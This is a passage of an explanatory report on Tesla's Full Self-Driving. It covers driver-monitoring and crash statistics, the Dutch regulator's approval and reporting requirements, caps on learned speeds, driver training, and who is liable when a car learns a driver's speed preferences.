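Tesla's own figures on driver attention are encouraging but hard to interpret. Of 513 million lane changes with Full Self-Driving in North America, 2.5%, or about 13 million, came within seven seconds after a warning from the driver-monitoring system. That count excludes any distraction the camera did not detect. Tesla also found 67% fewer signs of fatigue on highways with Full Self-Driving on than in manual driving, but it could not account for the time of day, which strongly affects fatigue.

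Crash data have the same problem. Tesla reports 40 to 69% fewer major collisions with Full Self-Driving than with manual driving in Teslas with active safety features. It acknowledges that drivers may use the system in easier conditions and that the comparison does not show cause and effect. Even if the system is safer overall, that would not show that monitoring is the reason or that the faster profiles are as safe as the slower ones.

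Not everyone accepts that monitoring is enough. ETSC repeats its serious concerns about hands-off driving and manoeuvres the car starts itself in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), and says the system appears to go beyond even the forthcoming amendments to Regulation 171. Monitoring would also achieve less if the car continued a manoeuvre after detecting that the driver was distracted, as Tesla requested.

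RDW now requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly, according to EVWire, and nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million km with the system in the Netherlands by the time of RDW's explanation. If these reports included takeovers, speeds and warnings for each setting, they could show whether a higher offset reduces interventions and whether drivers become less attentive.

A cap on the speeds a car may learn is easier to verify than a driver's attention, because engineers can check that no learned speed exceeds it. Similar caps could apply to following distance and cornering. The speed cap would have to use the current speed limit, since the limit may have changed after the car learned a speed. If the car detects the wrong limit, the cap would also be wrong.

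Explanations might help drivers understand what the car will do. Tesla requires drivers to watch a video and pass a quiz before using the European version of its system. Drivers who fail a question can retake the quiz, so passing does not guarantee much understanding. A car that learns speeds would also have to explain them, as some participants in the Porsche simulator study requested. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios recommend combining better interfaces with regulation, training and monitoring, but they did not test whether this reduces over-reliance.

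### Responsibility for a learned preference

With current systems, NHTSA, RDW and the Danish road authority all hold the driver responsible, and Tesla tells drivers that they are responsible for the car's speed at all times. TechRadar's *'I wasn't driving'* reports that owners are getting speeding tickets with Full Self-Driving on, which suggests that blaming the software has not spared them a fine.

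A manufacturer can still be liable for a design that contributed to a crash, even when the driver was responsible for supervising the car. Before it launched Mad Max, Tesla had lost a federal wrongful-death lawsuit that would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars.

The regulators' statements do not address learned preferences, which would make the driver's responsibility less clear. Selecting Mad Max or a 10% offset is a deliberate choice that the car can record, but a driver who accelerated through a bend three times may not know that the car has taken it faster ever since. In the Porsche simulator, the car even learned from four people's accidental interventions. Someone who borrows a car while the owner's profile is active could also crash at a speed they never chose.

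Courts would probably want to know what the car had learned, from whom, and whether it had notified the person driving. A manufacturer could make this easier to establish by logging every learned change and asking the driver to approve it before it takes effect. Approval would make the driver's preference explicit, but it would remove some of the convenience that makes implicit learning attractive.
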